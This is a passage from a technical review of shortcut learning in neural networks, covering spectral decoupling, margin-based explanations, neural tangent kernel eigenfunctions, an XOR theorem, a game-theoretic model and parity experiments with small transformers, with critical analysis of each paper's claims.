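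*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports a gain of 8.5 percentage points over weight decay on simulated data with a dominant feature. The simple penalty gave no improvement. The gain came from a variant with extra settings and, as in the previous example, required extensive tuning on the test set.

### Why the shortcut can win even at zero loss

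Starvation explains why a network learns the intended feature slowly, but slow learning could still succeed in the end, as it does in the two-weight model. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, constructed a linear task in which it doesn't. Each example has 300 coordinates:

- One coordinate equals the label, ±1, and is the intended feature.
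- One is the shortcut. It has the label's sign on 90% of training examples and the opposite sign on the rest, and its size is 10.
- The other 298 are random noise.

A linear model can reach zero loss in the limit by using the intended feature alone. Puli and colleagues trained one on 1,000 examples. It classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of test examples from a distribution in which the shortcut was usually wrong. Test accuracy stayed below 50% even after 50,000 epochs, when the training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the model hadn't got stuck at a high loss. It used the shortcut for most training examples and fitted the exceptions by memorising their noise.

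This happens because training moves toward a particular one of the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly. Once a linear model classifies all its training examples correctly, logistic loss keeps increasing the size of the weights. Their direction gradually approaches that of the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

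A simplified case with a single exception shows why this favours the shortcut. With the intended feature alone, a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1. The shortcut's coordinate is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, but it leaves the exception with a margin of −1. The exception's noise has a length of about 17, so weights on that noise with a length of about 0.12 can raise its margin to +1. If the noise doesn't overlap with that of other examples, the combined weights have a length of about 0.15, compared with 1 for the intended feature.

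Memorising gets harder as the number of exceptions grows, so the theorem of Puli and colleagues requires the anti-shortcut group to be small. It also requires a large enough shortcut and enough noise coordinates. Under these conditions, the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature and does no better than chance on new anti-shortcut examples. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

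The task also shows that similar levels of gradient conflict can lead to different outcomes. At the start of training, the cosine between its two group gradients is about −0.96. In the two-weight model with k = 10 it is −0.98, yet that model ends up relying on the digit. The two cases differ in whether the model has noise it can use to memorise the exceptions.

### Equal margins as a remedy

A model that relies on the shortcut gives shortcut-consistent examples larger margins than anti-shortcut ones. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that are lowest when every example has the same moderate margin. One of them, the σ-damped loss, falls as the margin grows, but rises once the margin becomes too large. They proved that in their linear task, with fewer coordinates than examples, a model can give all training examples equal margins only if it uses just the intended feature.

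Spectral decoupling is another of these losses. Puli and colleagues argue that it works because it equalises margins. It solves their linear task even though the task violates an assumption in Pezeshki and colleagues' proof of the starvation theorem, so the theorem can't explain why spectral decoupling works on that task.

They also tested the losses on CelebA, on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, and on CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, averaged over two runs.

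| Loss and tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| σ-damped, tuned with group labels | 79.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| σ-damped, tuned without group labels | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
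| Spectral decoupling, tuned without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Ordinary training does much better on CelebA here than the 40.4% Pezeshki and colleagues reported, so the benefit of spectral decoupling falls from 43 percentage points to 9. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could change ordinary training's result by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, much as their losses do. The loss curves of two runs fit this explanation but don't establish it.

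Their theorem about equal margins also does not cover large networks. When a network has more weights than training examples, many solutions give equal margins, including ones that memorise the examples, so equal margins alone do not determine which solution training reaches.

### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Another explanation starts from the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how training on one example affects the output on another. For inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights:

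K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

If K(x, x′) is large and positive, a step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. Under logistic loss, the dot product of the two examples' loss gradients is y·y′·σ(−m)·σ(−m′)·K(x, x′), where y and y′ are the labels and m and m′ are the margins. The labels and the kernel determine whether the examples conflict, while the margins only affect how strongly.

In extremely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel hardly changes during training, so the network learns each of the kernel's eigenfunctions independently, at a speed set by its eigenvalue. With squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the faster eigenfunction has 1% of its initial error left when the slower one still has 63%.

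*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calculated leading eigenfunctions for a simple nonlinear kernel. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters defined by the shortcut. They found that directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

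The shortcut also keeps more influence after training with squared error. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on cluster k's direction is

π‖μ‖ / (v + π‖μ‖²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ the distance of its centre from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. Take ‖μ‖ = 1 and v = 0.5. A cluster with 45% of the data then gets a weight of 0.47, and a cluster with 5% gets 0.09. With v close to zero, both weights are close to 1. The imbalance in cluster size therefore affects the final network only because the examples within each cluster vary.

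### What the two explanations dispute

Lim and colleagues agree with Puli and colleagues that networks learn the shortcut quickly and keep relying on it after the training loss is nearly zero, so the networks fit training examples that contradict the shortcut but misclassify new ones. The two groups disagree about whether a preference for large margins is the main cause.

Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty in spectral decoupling approaches infinity, the relative weights of the features approach those from training with squared error. Squared error doesn't reward ever larger margins, but in their setting, models trained with it still rely on the shortcut. They conclude that the max-margin preference is not the only major cause of shortcut reliance.

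Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the data. Puli and colleagues assume that one coordinate equals the label exactly, whereas in the clusters of Lim and colleagues every direction is noisy. In the two-weight model with k = 1, r = 0.9 and squared error, the best colour weight is zero if both readings are exact. If each reading has noise with a variance of 0.5, the best weights are 0.25 for colour and 0.53 for the digit. Colour then lowers the training loss by helping to correct errors in reading the digit. It is unclear which assumption fits photographs better, because the bird determines the label but a network may read the bird imperfectly.

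Lim and colleagues also tested their account on ResNet-18, a standard image network. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they found that shortcut labels had higher "availability" than true labels, meaning that they lined up more closely with the kernel's leading patterns. The evidence is modest because they chose the shortcut labels from trained networks' predictions on the test set, and the differences were small. For Waterbirds with a logistic-type loss, the difference after 1,000 steps was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 across runs.

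Availability also failed to predict the outcome in one case. On Waterbirds images with smaller birds, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, because most were. The background label had lower availability than the true label throughout training, but the final predictions were closer to the background label.

### What fixed features leave out

These theories are precise because they hold the network's features fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) assumes a constant kernel and gives the shortcut and the intended feature separate sets of weights. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* likewise divides the neurons into two groups that don't overlap. Under these assumptions, a neuron that detects water can't turn into one that detects the bird.

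With a constant kernel, the conflict between any two examples also stays the same throughout training, because the cosine between their gradients depends only on their labels and the kernel. The cosine between two groups' gradients can change only because some examples come to contribute more than others. A constant-kernel theory therefore can't explain changes in conflict caused by the network learning a new feature.

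If a model is linear in its weights and some setting of them classifies every training example correctly, logistic loss without weight decay has no stationary point. Cancellation between the two groups' contributions to the gradient therefore cannot explain a stalled run in such a model, because the contributions never cancel completely, although they can in a nonlinear network.

The features a network starts with affect which features it relies on after training. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs, with coat colour as the shortcut. Starting from random weights, the network relied on colour. After pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes cats and dogs, it relied more on the animal, and the true label had the higher availability. The kernel can describe each starting point, but a theory that keeps the kernel constant can't explain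 how pretraining changed it.

Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that the constant-kernel approximation is accurate only for very wide networks. Their experiments used ordinary networks, whose features change during training, so the results show that spectral decoupling can help outside the theory's assumptions. They don't show that starvation, as the theorem defines it, limited those networks' performance. In the two-weight model, both groups always push the digit weight up, even if only weakly, but in a nonlinear network the shortcut can actively suppress the intended feature.

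## Theory of when the shortcut suppresses the intended feature and when it does not

The neurons of a nonlinear network may need to represent the intended feature at least weakly before training can strengthen it, and a fast-growing shortcut can interfere with this process. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this interference occurs in one task if examples that contradict the shortcut are rare enough. The paper also gives a simplified calculation of how the intended feature might recover when such examples are more common.

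### The XOR task

Each example is a list of d inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither input alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability r = 1 − λ, where λ is the anti-shortcut share. The remaining inputs are random noise.

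The network has one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (a rule called ReLU) and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's output is the average over neurons. Four neurons are enough to solve the task exactly, because

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

equals the label, and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value.

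The network sees new examples at every training step, so it cannot keep the shortcut by memorising the examples where it fails, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues can.

### Alignment, growth and suppression

LaBonte and Muthukumar track two parts of each neuron's input weights. The shortcut weight multiplies the third input, and the signal weight measures how far the neuron has learned the XOR pattern. All weights start small and random.

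Early in training, each neuron's shortcut weight comes to match the sign of its output weight. A neuron with a positive output weight lowers the loss by firing when the shortcut is +1, so training increases its shortcut weight. If the output weight is negative, training decreases the shortcut weight. About half the neurons start with shortcut weights of the wrong sign, but these weights are so small that they flip within about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

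Once the signs agree, the shortcut weight and the output weight reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially for about log(log d)/η steps. The gradient driving this growth is proportional to ½ − λ, so it is weaker when anti-shortcut examples are more common. The signal weight can also grow exponentially, but the term that starts its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. This gives the shortcut a large head start, but the shortcut doesn't suppress the signal at this stage. By the end of this stage, the network's answer matches the third input on almost every example.

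*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes a similar early competition between the features under a constant kernel. The network learns the shortcut faster if β_s(2r − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature. Since 2r − 1 = 2(½ − λ), the anti-shortcut share λ slows the shortcut in the same way. But under a constant kernel, the network can learn the intended feature faster if that feature is strong enough. In the XOR task, it learns the shortcut faster for any fixed λ below ½ once d is large, because it starts with almost no signal.

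Suppression comes last and takes up most of the training time. Shortcut-consistent examples now have margins of about +M and anti-shortcut examples margins of about −M, and M keeps growing. In each step the shortcut weight changes by about

η × (shortcut weight) × (1 − λ − σ(M)), where σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^(−M)).

The last factor is ½ − λ when M is zero and shrinks as M grows, so the network learns the shortcut more slowly. The bound on the growth of the signal weight shrinks in proportion to e^(−M). This is partly due to gradient starvation, and the anti-shortcut examples are too rare to offset it.

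We interpret the formula for the early signal gradient as suggesting another cause. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same label but push a neuron's signal weight in opposite directions. If the neuron fires on both, the pushes cancel. A push remains only if the neuron fires on one and not the other, which requires its weighted sum, excluding the XOR inputs, to be close to zero. A large shortcut weight moves this sum away from zero, so the shortcut alone determines whether the neuron fires.

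These two inputs can both belong to shortcut-consistent examples, so the cancellation can happen within one group. The cosine between the two group gradients does not detect cancellation within a group.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem describes what happens as d grows. For a large constant C, it requires:

- a learning rate well above log(d)/d^C and well below 1/log³ d;
- a number of neurons well above log⁵ d and well below d^C;
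- a starting weight scale θ well above d^(−C/2) and well below 1/log^(5C) d;
- a batch size well above d·log⁶(d)/θ²;
- an anti-shortcut share λ well below 1/log d.

"Well below" means the ratio of the two quantities goes to zero as d grows. Under these conditions, after about log(d)/η steps, the network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − d^(−C) of shortcut-consistent examples and at most a fraction d^(−C) of anti-shortcut ones. If the starting weights shrink only as a power of 1/log d, the number of steps is smaller by a factor of log(log d). The result holds with probability at least 1 − d^(−C).

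The proof builds on a 2024 result by Margalit Glasgow, who showed that the same kind of network can learn XOR from about d examples, up to powers of log d, when the data contains no shortcut. With the shortcut, the network relies on the third input after that amount of training. The theorem gives the network's accuracy at that point and does not rule out that it would learn XOR later.

The condition on λ comes from the last phase. The proof requires the shortcut to keep growing until M reaches about log(log d), where e^(−M) is about 1/log d, but growth stops once e^(−M) falls to about λ. So λ must shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, which is a condition on the limit that no single dataset can satisfy or violate. The analysis of the earlier phases also holds for a fixed λ.

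LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations at fixed values of λ, with d = 100, ten neurons and batches of 5,000. At λ = 0.1, the shortcut grew and the signal stayed suppressed. At larger values, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. In further runs with 50 neurons and large λ, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. These individual runs were meant to illustrate the theory, so they don't establish the λ at which the outcome changes.

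### The point where the two groups balance

To explain the recovery, LaBonte and Muthukumar reduced the last phase to two equations for one representative neuron. Let u be the size of its signal weight and v the size of its shortcut weight, and let its output weight also have size v. The margins are

- m_c = v(u + v) for shortcut-consistent examples;
- m_a = v(u − v) for anti-shortcut examples.

With time t defined as the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate, the weights change as

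du/dt = v²u·[(1 − λ)σ(−m_c) + λσ(−m_a)]

dv/dt = v·[(1 − λ)σ(−m_c) − λσ(−m_a)].

The groups' contributions add in the equation for the signal and subtract in the equation for the shortcut. If there is no signal yet (u = 0), the shortcut weight stops changing when

v² = γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ).

At this balance point, the network's confidence equals the shortcut's accuracy. With λ = 0.1, γ* is 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence when the shortcut is right 90% of the time. The balance point is a stationary point of the kind derived earlier, here with a cosine of −1 and a norm ratio of 9.

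A network with exactly no signal would stay there. With a small signal, the balance point is only a temporary stop. The shortcut-consistent examples contribute (1 − λ)·λ to the bracket in the signal equation and the anti-shortcut examples contribute λ·(1 − λ), so each group supplies half of the push. The signal weight therefore grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*.

The intended feature's weight overtakes the shortcut weight at time log(√γ*/u₀)/R, where u₀ is its starting size. m_a then passes zero, so the network begins to classify anti-shortcut examples correctly. The table shows our calculations for u₀ = 0.01.

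| Anti-shortcut share λ | γ* | Growth rate R | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 12.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 10.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 21 |

At a learning rate of 0.05, 12.6 units of time is about 250 steps. At λ = 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the starting signal delays the crossing by 5.8 units of time.

In this model, the anti-shortcut examples help the intended feature grow by opposing the shortcut. They stop the shortcut from growing, which keeps some loss on the shortcut-consistent examples, so those examples continue to supply half of the gradient on the signal. As λ approaches zero, γ* grows without limit but R goes to zero, leaving too little gradient for the signal to grow.

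### How far to trust the crossing times

The slower crossing at λ = 0.4 is probably an artefact of the calculation, which sets the output weight equal to the shortcut weight. This is reasonable while the shortcut dominates the neuron. Near λ = ½, however, the shortcut carries almost no information, so v goes to zero and the whole neuron switches off in the equations. Glasgow's result shows that real networks learn XOR in that case, so the crossing times near λ = ½ should not be taken literally.

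The calculation may also be too optimistic at small λ, because it treats the proof's upper bound on the signal's growth as the actual growth. It predicts a crossing for every λ above zero, including 0.1, where the published run showed suppression. That run may have ended before the crossing, or the actual growth may be slower than the bound.

Another simplification is that the equations describe a single neuron, in which both features grow. In the simulations at fixed λ, the neurons with large signal weights were the ones with small shortcut weights, so the network had split into separate signal and shortcut subnetworks. Qiu and colleagues also found this split in experiments on Boolean tasks. It is consistent with the cancellation described above, because a neuron that the shortcut switches on and off has difficulty learning XOR.

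LaBonte and Muthukumar measure time from the balance point, but a real run must first reach it. They estimate that this adds a time at most proportional to log(1/θ), during which the signal changes by only a constant factor. They also ignore the growing signal's effect on the margins, which they expect to change the crossing time by an amount that doesn't depend on u₀. When we solved the two equations numerically with this effect included, the crossing time at λ = 0.1 increased from 12.6 to about 15.7.

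The feedback also helps explain why the shortcut weight declined in the simulations at larger λ. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest informally that the weight overshoots the balance point and then falls. In their equations, however, it approaches the balance point without overshooting and falls only when the signal grows. In these equations, v² never drops below γ*/2, so the neuron keeps at least half of the shortcut's original contribution to the margin. This agrees with the simulations, in which the network learned XOR without fully forgetting the shortcut.

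### The cosine while the signal grows

The same equations give a rough idea of what a gradient measurement would show during the recovery. If the terms in the two equations are treated as components of each group's push, the shortcut-consistent push points along (1, uv) and the anti-shortcut push along (−1, uv), where the first coordinate is the shortcut. The cosine is

(u²v² − 1)/(u²v² + 1).

This is the formula for the two-weight model with k = 1/(uv), except that k is no longer fixed. It starts at 67 for λ = 0.1 and u₀ = 0.01, and falls as the network learns the signal.

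The table shows our calculation for λ = 0.1, starting from the balance point. The anti-shortcut loss is the ordinary logistic loss.

| Time | Cosine, ignoring feedback | Cosine, with feedback | Anti-shortcut loss, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9996 | −0.9996 | 2.29 |
| 5 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 2.18 |
| 10 | −0.25 | −0.55 | 1.66 |

In the first five units of time, the signal weight grows about sevenfold, but the cosine changes by only 0.02. Batch noise could hide that change. If each gradient estimate has independent noise with a tenth of the gradient's norm, the noise alone moves the cosine from −0.9996 to about −0.99.

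A cosine near −1 doesn't distinguish a run that is about to recover from one that will take much longer. With starting signals of 0.01 and 0.001, the cosines are −0.9996 and −0.999996, but the crossings are 5.8 time units apart. The norm ratio doesn't help either, because it only rises from 9 to about 11 by time 10.

The anti-shortcut loss gives an earlier warning than the cosine because it changes in proportion to u, while the cosine changes in proportion to u², which is much smaller when u is small. By time 5, the loss has fallen by about 5%. Accuracy on anti-shortcut examples stays at zero in this model until the crossing, when the cosine is already about +0.45.

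This is only an illustration, because the signal equation comes from a bound in the proof and is not the exact gradient of a loss, and the cosine leaves out the output weight and the noise inputs. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not measure cosines between group gradients in their networks.

### Training examples as players in a game

Another theory from 2026 gives the randomness of training a larger role. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* treats each training example as a player in a population. Each player has one of two strategies, depending on whether its gradient mainly trains a subnetwork for the intended feature or one for the shortcut. After each update, the player's payoff is the drop in its own loss, which depends on how well its gradient lines up with the update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and players occasionally switch at random.

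The network can use either strategy on any example, whether shortcut-consistent or anti-shortcut. If it uses the shortcut strategy on an anti-shortcut example, it must also rely on noise to get the label right.

The payoffs depend on a number g between 0 and 1, which measures how much each strategy affects the other subnetwork.

| Player's strategy | Update trains the intended subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
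|---|---|---|
| Intended | P | −gP |
| Shortcut | gQ | Q |

P and Q are the errors that players using each strategy still have to correct. Both start at 1, and Q falls as the shortcut subnetwork is trained.

Each strategy does best when most players use it, so the population can settle on either. At the start, the intended strategy pays more only if over (1 + g)/2 of the players use it, which is 60% for g = 0.2. If training then raises the shortcut subnetwork's strength to 0.2 and leaves the other at zero, P is 1.04 and Q is 0.8. A population that uses only the intended strategy now earns more than one that uses only the shortcut, but the intended strategy still needs 53% of the players to start spreading.

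With full-batch training, every player's payoff depends on the whole population. The paper proves that the population then ends up using the shortcut strategy, in the limit where training lasts forever and random switches become very rare. The argument adapts a 1993 result from economics. When the intended strategy needs more than half the players, it takes fewer random switches to move the population to the shortcut than away from it.

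With mini-batches, each player's payoff depends only on the players in its batch. A few players with the intended strategy can earn high payoffs if they land in the same batch by chance. The number needed depends on the batch size, not the dataset size. In the example above, with a batch size of 128, it is about 670 players, or 1.1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. The paper proves that if the intended strategy has the higher payoff in a uniform population (P > Q) and the dataset is large enough, the population ends up using the intended strategy.

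A continuous version of the model adds noise to the data and to the optimisation. Under certain conditions, more data noise strengthens the shortcut and more optimisation noise weakens it. In a simulation that started with a strong shortcut subnetwork, low optimisation noise led the population to the shortcut strategy, and higher noise gradually led it to the intended one.

### The coloured-digit experiments

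The paper describes a test of these predictions on a two-class digit task in which colour matched the label on 90% of images. Colour accounted for 25.4% of the variation in the pixels and digit class for 16.6%, which is consistent with the networks learning colour first. A full-batch network and a network trained with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy, and they scored 97.10% and 98.06% respectively on ordinary test images. The full-batch network's gradients for individual images still clustered by colour, while the other network's clustered by digit class. The paper also reports that smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, estimated from images where the colour did not match the digit.

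The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size does not support the claim that full-batch training produces a network that relies mainly on the shortcut. Even if all the full-batch network's errors were on anti-shortcut images, it would have classified about 71% of those images correctly, compared with about 81% for the mini-batch network. Both networks therefore relied mostly on the digit.

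The number of updates also confounds the comparison. With 60,000 images, a batch size of 128 gives 469 updates per pass through the data, while full-batch training gives one. The paper does not report matching these counts, so the difference may come from the number of updates as well as their randomness.

### Testing the game's assumptions

The model assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist early in training. To check this, the paper froze a trained network and refitted its last layer, once to predict the digit class and once to predict colour, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the refitted layers used three for the digit and a different one for colour, so a few separate neurons were enough to read out each feature. The other neurons may also have encoded the features, because the penalty discourages using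 more neurons than necessary. The test also doesn't show whether the subnetworks were separate during training, because it used a network that was already trained.

The XOR results support the idea that separate subnetworks can form during training, but not that they exist from the start. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the shortcut dominates every neuron at the end of the growth phase. Signal neurons appear only later, in simulations with enough anti-shortcut examples. The game assumes separate subnetworks from the start, so it leaves out how they form, which is the hardest step in the XOR task.

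The model also assumes that the two strategies' gradients are orthogonal and equally long, and that their angles to the update stay constant. Orthogonal gradients do not interfere to first order, so a player's payoff should depend only on players with the same strategy. The payoff table nevertheless contains the cross terms −gP and gQ, because the paper replaces the actual sum of the gradients with a simpler update that trains each subnetwork in proportion to the share of players favouring it. The paper justifies this simplification by arguing that some effects on the other subnetwork do not show up in the loss immediately.

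The pessimistic claim about full-batch training depends on this simplified update as well as on the game. If the update is instead the actual sum of the gradients, the cross terms cancel (the calculation is ours), and the intended strategy has the higher payoff once its share exceeds Q/(P + Q). This threshold is 50% at the start, so neither strategy has an advantage. In the example with P = 1.04 and Q = 0.8 it is 43%, so full-batch training would favour the intended feature.

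Even with the simplified update, the claim applies only while the shortcut subnetwork is not too far ahead. The proof uses this condition and the algebra supports it, although the theorem as printed limits the intended subnetwork's lead instead. For g = 0.2 and an untrained intended subnetwork, the condition fails once the shortcut subnetwork's strength exceeds about 0.29.

The positive claim about mini-batches depends on an unrealistic timescale. For 670 players to gain the advantage, chance has to put nearly all of them into about six of the 469 batches, which has a probability far below one in 10^1000 per pass through the data. The proof works with any nonzero probability because it assumes that training can run forever. In ordinary training, a batch of 128 closely resembles the whole population, so the payoffs are usually close to those of full-batch training. The paper also describes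 the match between its random groups and real mini-batches as not entirely exact.

### Batch size in the two theories

The XOR theorem and the game seem to disagree about mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, which favours the shortcut in the theorem but the intended feature in the game. Batch size may explain the difference. The theorem requires far more than d·log⁶(d)/θ² examples per batch, which is about ten billion for d = 100 and θ = 0.01. Gradients averaged over so many examples contain almost no noise, so the theorem describes training that is close to the game's full-batch case. LaBonte and Muthukumar state that batches of one example, or reuse of the same data, would require different techniques.

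Large batches do not remove the disagreement for a fixed λ. The two equations for the XOR neuron contain no noise, yet the signal overtakes the shortcut. The two-weight model also comes to rely on the digit under full-batch training, but in the game, full-batch training leads to the shortcut in the long run.

Small batches could still help for a simpler reason than the one in the game. Near the balance point, recovery is faster when the signal weight is larger, and random variation between batches could occasionally increase that weight. At λ = 0.1, increasing it from 0.0001 to 0.01 would shorten recovery by about 12 units of time. To test this, an experimenter could train XOR networks at a fixed λ with different batch sizes but the same learning rate and number of updates, and record when the signal overtakes the shortcut.

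## A controlled test with small transformers on parity tasks

In Chou and Hoang's main task, each example is a sequence of five random integers between 0 and 19, and the label is the parity of their sum (odd or even). XOR is the same problem with two bits. The shortcut is the parity of the largest integer. In the sequence 3, 8, 15, 2, 7, the largest integer (15) and the sum (35) are both odd, so the sequence is shortcut-consistent. Replacing the 2 with 5 makes the sum 38, which is even, while the largest integer is still odd, so the new sequence is anti-shortcut.

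The shortcut needs only one of the five integers that the intended rule needs. The two parities agree in almost exactly half of the 3.2 million possible sequences (our calculation). A training set with r = 0.5 is therefore practically an ordinary random sample, in which the largest integer doesn't help predict the label.

Chou and Hoang trained on 16,384 sequences with r set to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and tested on two separate sets, one entirely shortcut-consistent and one entirely anti-shortcut. Their transformers had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence. They ran each setting 30 times, with different random starting weights (seeds), for 15,000 epochs per run. They counted a run as a success if the model classified the whole anti-shortcut test set correctly at any logged epoch, even if it lost that ability later.

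### Imbalance helps the two-layer networks

The table gives the percentage of successful runs at a weight decay of 0.1. In the second task, the shortcut is the parity of the first integer instead of the largest.

| Network | Largest integer, r = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 | First integer, r = 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 / 7 / 0 | 3 / 23 / 7 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 / 10 / 3 | 3 / 33 / 3 |
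| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 / 27 / 53 | 0 / 53 / 67 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 / 43 / 77 | 0 / 67 / 77 |

Two-layer networks learned the intended rule more often when the shortcut was right more often, the opposite of what Nam and colleagues found with coloured digits. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 23 successes out of 30 seeds. The first result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%, and the second with a rate between 59% and 88%.

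The results for one-layer networks are less uniform. With one head and the largest integer as the shortcut, success fell from 10 of 30 runs to none as r rose. With two heads, success was rare at every r. With the first integer as the shortcut, success peaked at r = 0.7.

In an easier version of the main task, with integers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at every value of r, including 0.5. Balanced data therefore doesn't always prevent a network of this size from learning a parity rule.

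Chou and Hoang propose shortcut saturation as the explanation. At high r, the network quickly learns the shortcut, and the loss and gradients on shortcut-consistent examples fall to nearly zero. The anti-shortcut examples, which the network still gets wrong, then have much larger gradients. In a network with enough capacity, these gradients reorganise the attention heads to compute the intended rule. A one-layer network has no spare capacity and keeps using the shortcut. At r = 0.5, saturation does not occur because the shortcut is right only half the time.

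At r = 0.9, the accuracies changed in the order this account requires. In two-layer networks, shortcut-consistent accuracy first rose to nearly 100% while anti-shortcut accuracy fell towards zero. In the runs that recovered, anti-shortcut accuracy then rose while shortcut-consistent accuracy stayed high. This recovery began anywhere from a few hundred to over 10,000 epochs into training.

### Successes that did not last

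The success rates count every run that reached 100% at least once, so they overstate how many networks finished with the intended rule. At a weight decay of 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% at r = 0.9, but 15 of them later fell back almost to shortcut performance. Only 6 of the 30 runs (20%) settled on the intended rule.

Some runs at a weight decay of 0.1 also regressed. When these networks succeeded, 97–100% of their attention heads met Chou and Hoang's test for computing the intended rule, but only 63–67% did at the last checkpoint. The paper doesn't report how many of the 23 successful runs at r = 0.9 kept the rule.

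Chou and Hoang call such a fall a "slingshot" regression, after an instability seen with Adam-like optimisers. The name fits these runs poorly, because the slingshots in *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) typically improved performance and disappeared as weight decay increased.

Studies of grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after fitting its training data, offer a closer parallel. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports large drops in test accuracy long after the network has learned the rule, although weight decay made the drop smaller in one of its networks. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), whether a network kept its rule varied by seed. At each of four weight decays from 0.1 to 2.0, three to five of the five runs kept it, with no clear trend. Stronger weight decay therefore doesn't cause regression in every setting,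 and the cause in the parity runs is unknown.

### Early and late conflict

Chou and Hoang report gradient measurements for six settings, all with a weight decay of 0.1 and the largest integer as the shortcut. The values are averages over seeds. The final cosine and the norm ratio are measured at the end of training.

| Network | r | Lowest cosine | Final cosine | Norm ratio | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
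| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.5 | −0.998 | −0.458 | 0.996 | 10/30 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.7 | −0.999 | −0.953 | 2.366 | 2/30 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.9 | −0.999 | −0.978 | 8.843 | 0/30 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.5 | −0.978 | 0.122 | 0.987 | 0/30 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.7 | −0.991 | −0.498 | 2.568 | 13/30 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0.9 | −0.993 | −0.077 | 16.824 | 23/30 |

The lowest cosine similarity was about −0.98 or below in every setting, so strong conflict occurred both where networks succeeded and where they failed. Chou and Hoang call this conflict universal and argue that the outcome depends on whether the network later resolves it.

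The gradients conflict strongly at r = 0.5 even though the shortcut carries no information there, probably because a network that hasn't yet found the sum rule gets almost no gradient from the data as a whole. Each group makes up half of the data, so the two groups' gradients must nearly cancel. In all 30 two-layer runs at r = 0.5, the cosine was lowest at epoch 100, when Chou and Hoang took their first measurement. If so, a cosine of −0.98 reflects a lack of progress on the sum and would appear whether or not the network later learned the rule.

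By the end of training, the one-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.7 and 0.9 still had an average cosine of about −0.95 or lower, while the two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9 averaged close to zero. Chou and Hoang take this to mean that the two gradients realigned in the successful runs. But the final cosines varied widely across the 30 two-layer runs, with a standard deviation of 0.697, and the average doesn't show whether the runs with higher cosines were the ones that succeeded.

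The final cosine is measured after the outcome, so even a close match between them would not show that the cosine predicts the outcome. Chou and Hoang computed the gradients on the same held-out sets they used to measure accuracy. In a network that has solved both sets, a cosine near zero may just reflect high anti-shortcut accuracy. The paper describes the cosine's rise at r = 0.9 as coinciding with success, which leaves open whether the rise came first.

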